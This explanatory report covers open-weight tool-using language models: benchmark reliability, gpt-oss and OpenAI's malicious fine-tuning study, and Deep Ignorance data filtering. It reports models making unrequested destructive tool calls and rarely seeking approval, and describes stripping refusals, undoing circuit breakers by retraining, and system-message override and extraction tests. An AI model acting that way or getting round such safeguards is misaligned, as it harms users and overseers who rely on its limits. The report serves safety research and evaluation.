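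ToolLLaMA did about as well on services from categories missing from its training data as on familiar ones. This suggests that it had learned to read documentation rather than just memorise particular services. Reading documentation is the more valuable skill for users because it lets the model work with a new tool as soon as someone describes it.

OpenAI could see the requests to its closed model that produced ToolLLaMA's training data, and could in principle have closed the account that sent them. It had no such control over ToolLLaMA once the team had published the weights. Neither ToolLLM nor the earlier paper by Xu and colleagues tests how the trained models respond to harmful requests or to instructions planted in a service's reply.

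### An unreliable judge and vanishing services

ChatGPT wrote ToolLLM's requests, solved them and graded the results. The training data therefore contains only requests that ChatGPT could solve, and the grading would miss any errors that ChatGPT couldn't recognize.

A model could also pass by giving up, if the judge decided that the request was impossible or that the model had tried every API without success. This is reasonable, since an honest refusal is better than an invented answer, but it makes the pass rate depend heavily on which requests the judge considers possible.

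*StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that the judge was inconsistent about which requests were solvable. ToolLLM's two lead authors were on the team, so the group was partly checking its own work. The team ran ChatGPT on the same 200 requests three times with a single line of reasoning and three times with a tree search. The judge labelled 151 to 168 requests solvable in the single-line runs, but only 116 to 132 in the tree-search runs. Requests labelled unsolvable counted as passes, so the pass rate rose from 32–38% to 47–55%, while the number of answers the judge marked as solved stayed between 16 and 22 in every run. Much of the search's apparent advantage in this test came from the judge labelling more requests unsolvable.

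Human annotators then checked samples of the verdicts. The model behind ToolLLM's judge was right 68% of the time about whether an answer solved the request, but only 56% about which of two answers was better, not far above chance. GPT-4 did better, at 74% and 78%. Each sample had only 50 questions, but the results suggest that the agreement reported in ToolLLM is optimistic.

The services were also unreliable. When Guo and colleagues reran one group of tests with the tree search, ToolLLaMA's pass rate fell from 57% to 34%, while ChatGPT's barely changed, from 54.5% to 53.2%. The team then called every API in the collection and found that only 44% worked.

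Errors in ToolBench's own files were the largest single cause of failure. They caused about a quarter of all calls to fail, and the team corrected them. Another 22% failed because a service was unreachable, had gone or had changed the values it expected, and 6% lacked authorisation. Some functions had carried warnings. For example, two of the three hotel functions listed with the cat request have "(Deprecated)" in their names, which is how developers mark a function they plan to withdraw.

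StableToolBench replaced the live services with a virtual server. When a model makes a call, the server first searches about 165,000 saved replies for one to the same call. If it finds none, it tries the real service. If that fails, GPT-4 reads the documentation and up to five real examples, then makes up a plausible reply. The team also had three closed models pick out the solvable requests, 765 of 1,100, and used GPT-4 as the judge. Scores then hardly changed even when the researchers disabled half of the tools.

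On this steadier test, with the tree search, ToolLLaMA completed 47% of requests, ChatGPT 63% and the GPT-4 of mid-2023 59%. The search still helped every model, as ToolLLM had claimed, but ToolLLaMA was now some way behind ChatGPT, its teacher, rather than nearly tied with it. ToolLLaMA was much better than open models that could not complete a single request.

Because StableToolBench's simulated replies only have to be believable, it can show that a model handles replies sensibly but not that a user would get the truth. If a model asks for today's temperature, for example, any reasonable number will do. StableToolBench also increased the dependence on closed models, since GPT-4 now simulated the services as well as acting as the judge. Guo and colleagues wanted to use an open model for the simulation but found none good enough. A year later, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) trained a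 dedicated model to imitate more than 7,000 real APIs. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) went back to working tools, using the Model Context Protocol in the hope that its interfaces would be more stable. *ParaTool* (2026) still used StableToolBench.

### Open models on function-calling tests in 2026

Developers now usually train models to use tools before releasing them, as OpenAI did with its open-weight gpt-oss. Training has also moved beyond imitating a teacher model. *ToolVerse* (2026), for example, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises in simulated tool environments and training reinforces the behaviour that succeeds.

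The best-known test of tool calls, or "function calling", is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which the Gorilla team set up. In March 2024, Willison (2024) noted in *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard* that the team's own Gorilla was the only non-proprietary model in the top ten. The leaderboard's first tests compared the structure of a call with a correct answer, as Gorilla's had. Later tests run whole conversations against simulated services, such as a file system or a trading account, and check the state the model leaves them in. The leaderboard's paper, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, reports that the best models excel at single calls but still struggle with memory and long tasks.

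Quite small open models can now handle single calls. In *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026), the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 scored between 77% and 95% on two of the easier categories. The result depended on how the harness asked for the call. The makers of another model, Apertus, aim for full openness beyond the weights. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), its 70-billion-parameter version rose from 58% to 70% on the leaderboard's single-turn tests, within 1.5 points of Meta's Llama 3.3 of the same size. The smaller Apertus nearly doubled its score on requests for which no tool was suitable, after its makers added training conversations in which tools were available but not needed.

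On longer research tasks, closed models still lead on average. *BioStudyBench* (2026) gave models data and tools and asked them to reproduce the findings of recent biomedical studies. Open-weight models passed 70% of the tasks and closed models passed 89%. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, reached 81%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 95%. The gap was smaller in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), which covers defensive security work. The typical closed model was ahead on most measures, but the best open-weight and best closed models were never more than 0.04 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

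An open model can even outscore a closed one on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tests. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) ran these tests on 11 open models with up to 8 billion parameters and two closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small open model specialised in tool use, averaged 70.1%, compared with 64.9% for Sonnet. A $100 budget ruled out Anthropic's stronger models, so the comparison excludes the best closed systems.

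The lead also disappeared when Kovalenko and Redchych looked at how the models had reached their results. The official score ignores extra calls as long as the service ends up in the right state, so they also failed any conversation in which a model repeated an action, such as posting a message, or made a destructive call the user had not asked for. They counted a call as destructive if it deleted or overwrote data, reached other people, moved money or acted in the physical world. Llama-xLAM-2-8B then dropped to 53.6% and Sonnet to 59.1%. In the 200 basic conversations, the open model made 48 unrequested destructive calls and Sonnet made 17. Such calls were especially common when the function a model needed was missing and it used a destructive one instead.

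Kovalenko and Redchych also tested "read-only" and "destructive" labels like those that OpenAI now requires on plugin tools. Adding the labels to function descriptions made no measurable difference to any of the eight open and closed models they tried, but the researchers did not tell the models to use the labels. The models also rarely asked for permission when a simulated user was there to give it. Of 712 conversations that called for a destructive action, no model completed more than six with every such action approved in advance. For now, a user who wants to be asked first needs a harness or an outside service that requires approval.

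## gpt-oss: an open model released with tool use built in, and its worst-case test

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. They were its first open language models in half a decade, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Unlike the chat models behind Open Assistant, they were trained to call tools before release. OpenAI also published a study in which its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, to estimate what attackers might do with it.

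The larger model has 117 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, but uses only about 5 billion of them for each token. It fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes. Both work only with text. Their licence, Apache 2.0, lets people alter them and use them commercially.

### How gpt-oss learned to use tools

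The open projects of early 2023 had to explain tool calling to a model in the prompt, and the model often got the format wrong. OpenAI instead trained gpt-oss to use a fixed format called harmony. Every message in this format is labeled as coming from the system, the developer, the user, the model or a tool. OpenAI trained the models to follow the source that comes earlier in that list when two messages conflict. Tool results rank last, so text on a web page should not be able to overrule the user.

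Each message from the model also has a channel. Reasoning goes in "analysis", calls to a developer's functions normally go in "commentary", and the answer to the user goes in "final". A program can tell these apart without interpreting the text, so an explanation in English should no longer prevent it from reading a correct command, as sometimes happened with open models in 2023.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes training the models with reinforcement learning similar to that used for o3, one of the company's closed reasoning models. ToolLLaMA had instead learned by copying ChatGPT's solutions. OpenAI taught gpt-oss to use a browser for searching the web and opening pages, a Python notebook that keeps its results between calls, and any other functions a developer describes. The models can call a tool in the middle of their reasoning, read the result and continue.

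Tools raised the larger model's score from 92.5% to 97.9% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 14.9% to 19.0% on HLE, a set of very hard questions. They raised its score on the science questions in GPQA by less than a point. In a test of function calling set in a simulated shop, the larger model scored 68% and the smaller one 55%. OpenAI judged the larger model close on coding and tool use to o4-mini, a closed model it had released that spring.

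### One tool call, and what the developer supplies

In its guide to the harmony format, OpenAI (2025) uses the example of a weather function called get_current_weather. The developer's message describes the function, which needs a location and can also take a temperature unit, with Celsius as the default. The user wants to know the weather in "SF". The model notes in the analysis channel that it needs the function, then addresses this message to it in the commentary channel:

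`{"location": "San Francisco"}`

The model ends the message with a special marker for a tool call. The developer's program has to recognise the marker, stop the model, look up the weather and add the result to the context as a message from the tool:

`{"sunny": true, "temperature": 20}`

The program then runs the model again so the model can answer the user. The result contains no unit, so the model has to infer from the function's description that 20 is in degrees Celsius.

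The models were therefore trained to call tools, but the weights don't include the tools themselves. A developer has to run the software that fetches pages and executes code, even for the browser and Python notebook used in training. OpenAI published basic harnesses for both as a starting point. The developer also decides whether the code runs in a sandbox, which accounts the model can use and whether a person must approve an action.

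A harness can also make the model worse at using tools. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns hosts that a prompt in the wrong format will at minimum make function calling worse. After each tool call, the harness must also give the model back its earlier reasoning, until the model reaches a final answer. If the harness deletes this reasoning too early, the model has the tool's result but no record of why it called the tool. Many developers never deal with these details because hosting software such as Ollama handles the format.

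### Why refusals are a poor test of an open model

According to the gpt-oss model card, attackers could fine-tune the model to remove its refusals or make it better at causing harm, and OpenAI could not intervene afterwards. OpenAI therefore had to assess both the model it was releasing and what other people could turn it into.

Earlier developers had mostly not run this kind of worst-case test. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, note that recent open releases, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. These refusal rates describe only the released version. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored 0% because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it further, it scored above 20%, their estimate for human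 experts.

The difference may matter more for larger models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, compared open models with and without their safeguards, using models from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. The gap in dangerous capabilities was wider for larger models.

### How OpenAI played the attacker

Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, call their method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss a good deal further. To simulate the attacker, the researchers used the reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

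OpenAI first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities stayed intact. OpenAI then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. The company published only a general description of the method and did not release the altered models.

The researchers wanted to know whether the model could reach "High" capability under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The framework also covers AI that improves itself, but the researchers judged gpt-oss too far below the High level in that area for fine-tuning to get it there.

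### Biology training with a browser

The biology training combined specialist questions with web browsing, because OpenAI had found earlier that browsing substantially raised scores on tests of biological risk. The released model could already browse, and the researchers trained it to browse better. They also gave it extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where it was furthest behind human experts.

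OpenAI compared the result with a version of o3 that did not refuse and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table combines these findings with the expert scores OpenAI used for comparison.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
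| Mistakes in published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Mistakes in unpublished lab procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36% | Lower | Clearly better |

In the model card, o3 scores highest on practical knowledge and on both tests of lab procedures. The study used a version of gpt-oss from shortly before release, so its scores do not exactly match the card's. A one-point difference on such a test means little.

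SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about as well as o3 and three to five points above a version of DeepSeek R1 with browsing. In a wider assessment, in which people also tried to get dangerous help from the model, SecureBio rated it below o3 in reliability and depth.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to the removal of refusals and to browsing, but they do not say in the text how much browsing added on each test. Paper Notes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a machine-made summary of the study, lists scores that apparently come from the study's charts. By these figures, with refusals removed, browsing raised the practical-knowledge score from 67% to 75%, and the extra biology training added almost nothing. On ProtocolQA, browsing and the extra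 training each added about three points. On a SecureBio virology test, the score fell from 42% to 38% with browsing. These numbers are approximate at best, since the summary and the study's text differ on whether o3 or gpt-oss did better on practical knowledge.

If the figures are roughly right, an attacker could get much of the gain in practical knowledge from a browser and a model that no longer refuses, without specialist biology data. Reaching the worst case would then take fewer resources than the study's budget suggests.

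OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, but the model was not visibly weaker in biology than o4-mini, which had seen about twice as much biology-related data.

### Cybersecurity training in a terminal

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss as an agent on 264 "capture the flag" challenges. These are puzzles in which a player finds a hidden piece of text by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program or deciphering something. The model could type commands in an isolated computer environment, run standard security tools and browse the web, but the researchers blocked websites that contained solutions.

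The training made little difference. On professional-level challenges, which the team had kept out of the training, the score rose only slightly, within the margin of error. The model card puts the trained model three percentage points below o3. The team also tested the models on five simulated networks, where an agent has to chain several steps into a complete attack. Every model, including o3, scored zero unaided. The study implies that the models had some success when given a rough plan, but the model card reports none.

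Browsing contributed almost nothing here. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and it found useful information in only 4%. Removing refusals could not help either, because the released gpt-oss never refused these tasks.

Most failures happened because the model misjudged time limits, waited on slow commands, had trouble with the format of its tools or gave up on promising approaches, problems that had little to do with security. The researchers tried remedies such as having the model propose several next steps and pick the best, but none added more than four percentage points.

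An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how much that would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results:

`share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)`

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α adjusts for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If attempts were independent, α would be 1, and a model with a 10% chance per attempt would have a 19% chance of succeeding within two attempts. On this curve, gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. The researchers thought needing so many attempts would deter someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed, but might be feasible for a well-funded group searching open-source code for weaknesses on its own computers. No host can limit the number of attempts when the attacker runs the model privately.

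### From "little worse than what exists" to "safe to release"

OpenAI justified the release with two comparisons. The fine-tuned model generally performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below the High capability level, and little better than open models that anyone could download. An internal group of safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

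The comparison with other open models supports an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, an attacker could have used Kimi K2 or DeepSeek R1 instead. One weakness in the tests strengthens this argument. The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models and tested most of them without a browser, so those models were probably more capable in an attacker's hands than their scores suggest. The true advantage of gpt-oss was therefore probably smaller than the measured one, and the models already in circulation may have been more dangerous than anyone had measured.

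Factors other than test scores also matter to an attacker. The larger gpt-oss model fits on one GPU, which could make it cheaper to run and adapt than a bigger model with the same score. Wallace and colleagues list ease of fine-tuning among the factors they did not measure.

The comparison with o3 depends on how far o3 was below the High level, and OpenAI has not published a threshold. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it makes such decisions through "a holistic process". It later said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them.

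The choice of threshold could change whether a model counted as matching the experts. On the practical-knowledge test, every model scored above 63%, the level that only the top fifth of individual experts reached, but below 80%, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. METR pointed out that o3 had beaten the experts on all four of OpenAI's earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA. The outside reviewers also recommended dropping ProtocolQA because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it as a unique source of evidence and added TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also fell short of the experts. The case that these models were below High therefore relied heavily on their difficulty finding mistakes in lab procedures.

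There was little room for error. In July 2025, less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had decided to treat its hosted ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. Written tests, including these, cannot measure how well a novice would do in a laboratory with a model's help.

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally ahead of that model. Other companies then released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. This conclusion was fair given the models available at release, but gpt-oss itself had not changed between the comparisons.

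Every developer can use the same argument. If each new open model scores three points above the best earlier one, no single release is a large step, but ten of them raise the level by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to also consider absolute risk, so that a series of small steps does not take open models to the High level unnoticed. They expect that even small open models could reach the High level if progress continues.

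Later open models, including GLM-5.2, soon overtook gpt-oss. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* places GLM-5.2 only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Gpt-oss is now less useful to attackers because they can choose a better model, but the total risk from open models is rising. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK AI Security Institute called the growing cyber capabilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

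The study assumed an attacker with a few million dollars for fine-tuning and OpenAI's training software. Most criminals would spend far less and few have that software, so the study probably overestimates the danger from them. It is less informative about governments and large companies. OpenAI's assumptions also excluded a case METR describes, in which a biology start-up heavily retrains gpt-oss for legitimate research and publishes the resulting model. An attacker could start from that model without paying for the retraining. Because people share altered copies of open models, together they could build more than one attacker's budget would allow.

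The study gave the model a fairly simple harness with a browser and a terminal, and its training data included no real, previously unknown software flaws. The study cites work in which more elaborate harnesses, which track progress and divide a task among several agents, raised performance. A better harness might reduce many of the cyber failures, such as mishandled time limits. ToolLLaMA is a precedent, since a tree search more than doubled its original pass rate without changing the weights. A few remedies failed in 2025, which is some evidence that gpt-oss would not improve as much, but people can keep trying new harnesses on the same weights for years.

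On this evidence, gpt-oss probably gave attackers little in August 2025 that they could not get from other open models. That does not establish that it was safe to release, but it is a reasonable ground for releasing one model if the risk from those other models was already acceptable. The study does not settle whether it was, and its authors do not present it as a final judgement on the risk of gpt-oss.

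### What outsiders reviewed, and what they thought

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22 and called six of its own urgent. It counted five of those six as carried out and the sixth, about clear thresholds, as partly addressed.

METR's review was deliberately limited to changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its public post. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though METR states that its conclusions did not change. The review is good evidence that outsiders improved the tests, for instance by prompting more training on lab procedures, but METR did not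 endorse the release.

Commentators differed over how cautious OpenAI should have been. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, had hoped for a model small enough to run on a phone, partly because smaller models carry less risk of misuse, and was glad that OpenAI had released nothing larger than 120 billion parameters. The guest commentary in AI Frontiers objected to the caution. It noted that OpenAI had approved gpt-oss partly because the model trailed closed models such as GPT-5, which was released two days later. It argued that keeping the best models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could create "a new form of digital feudalism".

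OpenAI said it wanted open models to exist because developers can adapt them to their needs, and because they may be especially useful for health care in places where privacy or cost rules out a hosted service. The larger gpt-oss model nearly matched o3 on HealthBench, a test built on realistic health conversations.

### Replacing the host's safeguards

OpenAI called its gpt-oss documentation a "model card" instead of the usual "system card" because other people would build the systems around the model. In the card, OpenAI tells developers and businesses that in some contexts they will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections built into its own products. It does not specify those contexts or fully list the safeguards. A company that offers gpt-oss to the public has to decide for itself whether to screen requests, monitor accounts or require approval for risky tool calls.

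The card's test results show where such help is most necessary. The table gives the share of tests that each model passed.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists known tricks for obtaining advice on non-violent crime | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Keeps the system message secret from a user | 83% | 88% | 99% |
| Follows the system message when a user tries to override it | 78% | 64% | 92% |

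The gpt-oss models resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, but were worse at following the system message when it conflicted with the user's message. OpenAI concludes that developers may be less able to prevent misuse by writing rules into the system message. It suggests that they fine-tune the models against the jailbreaks they encounter, which open weights allow.

The card tests this ranking only with conflicts involving a user's message. It doesn't test instructions placed in a web page or another tool's result, which the models should trust least, so a developer who connects gpt-oss to a browser cannot tell from the card how well it resists that kind of prompt injection. But without a browser, the larger model gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and OpenAI notes that looking things up tends to reduce such errors.

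As another safeguard, developers can monitor the models' visible reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, including before a tool call goes out. OpenAI avoided training the models to make this reasoning look acceptable, because earlier research had found that such training can teach a model to hide its intentions. But the unfiltered reasoning may contain harmful or invented material, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* warns that it could also reveal a developer's private instructions. OpenAI tells developers not to show it directly to users.

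## Deep Ignorance: what happens when a model trained without dangerous knowledge can search

OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss before testing how dangerous the model could become, because a capable attacker would do the same. In *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tried to make removing refusals useless to an attacker. They deleted text related to biological threats from the training data and trained models on the rest, so that the models would have little to reveal about the subject even without refusals.

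Models trained on filtered data resisted tampering better than models with earlier safeguards built into their weights. But when the researchers gave the filtered models the relevant text, as a search tool would, they could answer questions about the missing subject almost as well as an ordinary model.

### How the filter chose what to remove

The researchers avoided truly dangerous information by using WMDP-Bio, a public test of roughly 1,270 multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to dangerous work, and 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects. This let them publish most of their methods and data.

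The training data had more than 400 million documents, so the filter had to use little compute. In the first stage, a program looked for 6,178 blocked terms, which a language model had extracted from about 15,000 of the papers. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed immediately. In the second stage, a small classifier read the rest and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted material. For example, the blocklist might flag advice to cover your cough to avoid spreading pathogens, but the classifier would let it through.

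In a test that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless, so it needed that second check.

The team compared two filters. The "strong filter" deleted every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8% to 9% of the total. The "weak filter" did the same for most of training, but in the final phase, which had a larger share of scientific text, it used the classifier and removed about 5% of documents.

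Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. Each model took about five days to train on 128 GPUs, and the team's computing contract for all its training runs came to $476,000. A developer already planning to train a model would need little extra computing to use the filter, but nobody can add one to a finished model. *Open Technical Problems* also warns that a developer may not discover a faulty filter until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

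### What the filtered models knew

All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. Only the choice of documents differed, so the filter is the most likely cause of any large difference in their scores.

Models can do well on multiple-choice tests without knowing the subject. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. They also ran a version of the test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The table gives the scores in per cent.

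| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, answers rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

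When the models rated each answer separately, filtering reduced their scores to about chance. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, though some of that may be skill at guessing. Deep Ignorance also tested whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were less familiar with exam questions. Extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about two points each, so the gap remained.

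Filtering hardly changed general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by less than two points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The weak filter's seven-point gain on LAMBADA probably means little, since the extra exam practice moved the same score by eight to ten points.

These were weak models even for 2025. The team trained them only until the unfiltered one reached 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and never taught them to chat or use tools. There was little relevant knowledge to remove. According to *Open Technical Problems*, it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn from fewer examples, would need a more thorough filter.

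### Teaching the subject back

The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on the kind of papers they had filtered out. They used about 300 million tokens over 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights), which took about 17 hours on two GPUs.

For comparison, Deep Ignorance also tested attacks on models protected by circuit breaking, a leading method that developers apply after the main training. It scrambles a model's internal processing when the model deals with a forbidden subject. A small amount of retraining removed this protection and returned the model's score to the level of the unfiltered model. Even training on harmless Wikipedia articles undid it.

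The filtered models learned nothing about the missing subject from the Wikipedia articles. They did learn from the biology papers, but after 10,000 steps they still scored below the original unfiltered model.

Stephen Casper, one of the study's two lead authors, said in the University of Oxford's announcement that a filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This is an overstatement, because the filtered models' scores did rise. In their summary, O'Brien and colleagues claim only that filtered models resist such training, and they do not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data.

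The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the models with circuit breaking, but 10,000 steps is still a modest amount. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think good training data may be harder to get. Creating the WMDP papers and questions cost more than $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably be even harder to assemble. But only one group has to pay for this if it publishes the retrained model.

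### Putting the answer in front of the model

An agent with a search tool can look up information its model is missing, which is faster than retraining the model. Deep Ignorance estimated how much this would help by using 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of 1,000 of the biology papers. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could already answer and that anyone else would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models took the test "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

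The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract, but only slightly below the unfiltered model when given it. The study shows the exact scores only in a chart. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the gap remained because a model does best when it can combine information in the prompt with knowledge from training.

The researchers gave the models the right passage every time instead of having them search, which they compare to using a search tool with perfect results. Real searches return irrelevant and contradictory pages, and a model that knows nothing about a field may not know what to look for or which source to trust. The questions were also easy for anyone who had the passage. The test shows that a filtered model can read about the missing subject, but not that it could find scattered information and turn it into a workable plan. Agents in 2026 are much better at searching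 and reading than these small models were, so a filter probably hinders them less.

Adding circuit breaking to the filter closed this gap at first. The combined model did badly even with the abstract in its prompt, because circuit breaking interferes with how a model processes a subject, wherever the information comes from. The combination also worked better than either defence alone when the researchers put solved examples in the prompt or altered the model's internal signals as it ran.

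But every defence failed, including the combination, when the models were retrained and then given the abstracts. The two defences depend on each other. Circuit breaking has to stop the model from using what it reads, and retraining removes circuit breaking. A person who runs the weights privately can both retrain the model and let it search.

### Does a model that searches add anything?

A person can find anything that a model can find with a search tool. "Deep Ignorance" (2025) made this point in a footnote and concluded that a model trained without dangerous knowledge but able to search would probably give an attacker limited help.

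O'Brien (2026) no longer accepts that argument and thinks he relied too much on what chatbots could do in the summer of 2025. He writes that he knows how to code but still gets "tremendous uplift" from the Claude agents that run his experiments day and night. Likewise, an agent that can read hundreds of papers in an afternoon could help someone who would never have got through them alone. He now worries that the paper gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering, and thinks it should have stressed that filtering is not enough once people can download the weights.

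His example doesn't fully apply to biology. An agent that writes code can run it, see the error and try again within seconds. Laboratory work is slower, and part of the skill is recognizing why a procedure failed, which written sources often don't explain. A model trained on thousands of papers may pick up some of this skill, which a few search results may not provide. The open-book test could not measure this because its answers were in the abstracts.

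The gpt-oss tests slightly support the distinction, since browsing seems to have helped with practical biology knowledge but not with the virology test.

Filtering should also help when the information is obscure, unpublished or behind a login, because a search may return nothing useful and the model cannot fill the gap from memory. A model that has to look things up also depends on search engines, journals and databases, whose operators can restrict access or watch for suspicious requests. They lose this control if the user already has copies of the documents.

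O'Brien and colleagues see the ability to use supplied information as an advantage for hosted models. A company could filter sensitive biology out of a model, keep it in a separate database, and let the model consult it only for trusted users. The model would then be useful to a vaccine researcher but have little information on the subject to give an anonymous user.

Better reasoning could weaken filtering even without a search tool. When O'Brien announced the results, a reader objected that a capable enough model might infer the missing facts from general chemistry and physics, which no developer wants to filter out. The study used only small models, so it could not settle this. O'Brien now expects aggressive filtering may work for a while but will fail as models become more capable.

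### Other attempts at safeguards that survive tampering

*Deep Ignorance* also reports a failed attempt to teach the models false biology. The researchers had Claude rewrite the papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and added these versions to the final phase of training. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone. In several tests it even raised the models' scores, perhaps because the false papers still made them familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

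Reviews from 2026 rank filtering highly among the available methods, though the other methods are weak. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said that the best safeguards added after the main training usually survive only a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, or a couple of hundred at most. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), calls careful selection of training data "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". It also advises societies to prepare for misuse, because they cannot rely on prevention alone once weights are public.

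*Open Technical Problems* similarly argues that people can undo any safeguard in any model with enough data and training, so developers can only hope to make this burdensome. These conclusions are not fully independent, because Casper was a lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, the first author of *Open Technical Problems*, and a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus.

Filtering training data does not always work. OpenAI's filter made no visible difference to gpt-oss, and *Open Technical Problems* suggests that success may depend on details of the method, which developers rarely publish. Removing a whole scientific field seems to work better than removing a niche topic.

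Filtering also seems to have little effect on how a model behaves. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works better for scientific facts because they are precise and appear in few documents, while a model can be abusive, or willing to obey a harmful request, without any precise knowledge. This is a serious limitation for agents, because a filtered model without refusals may still try to do what its user asks, including searching for whatever it doesn't know.

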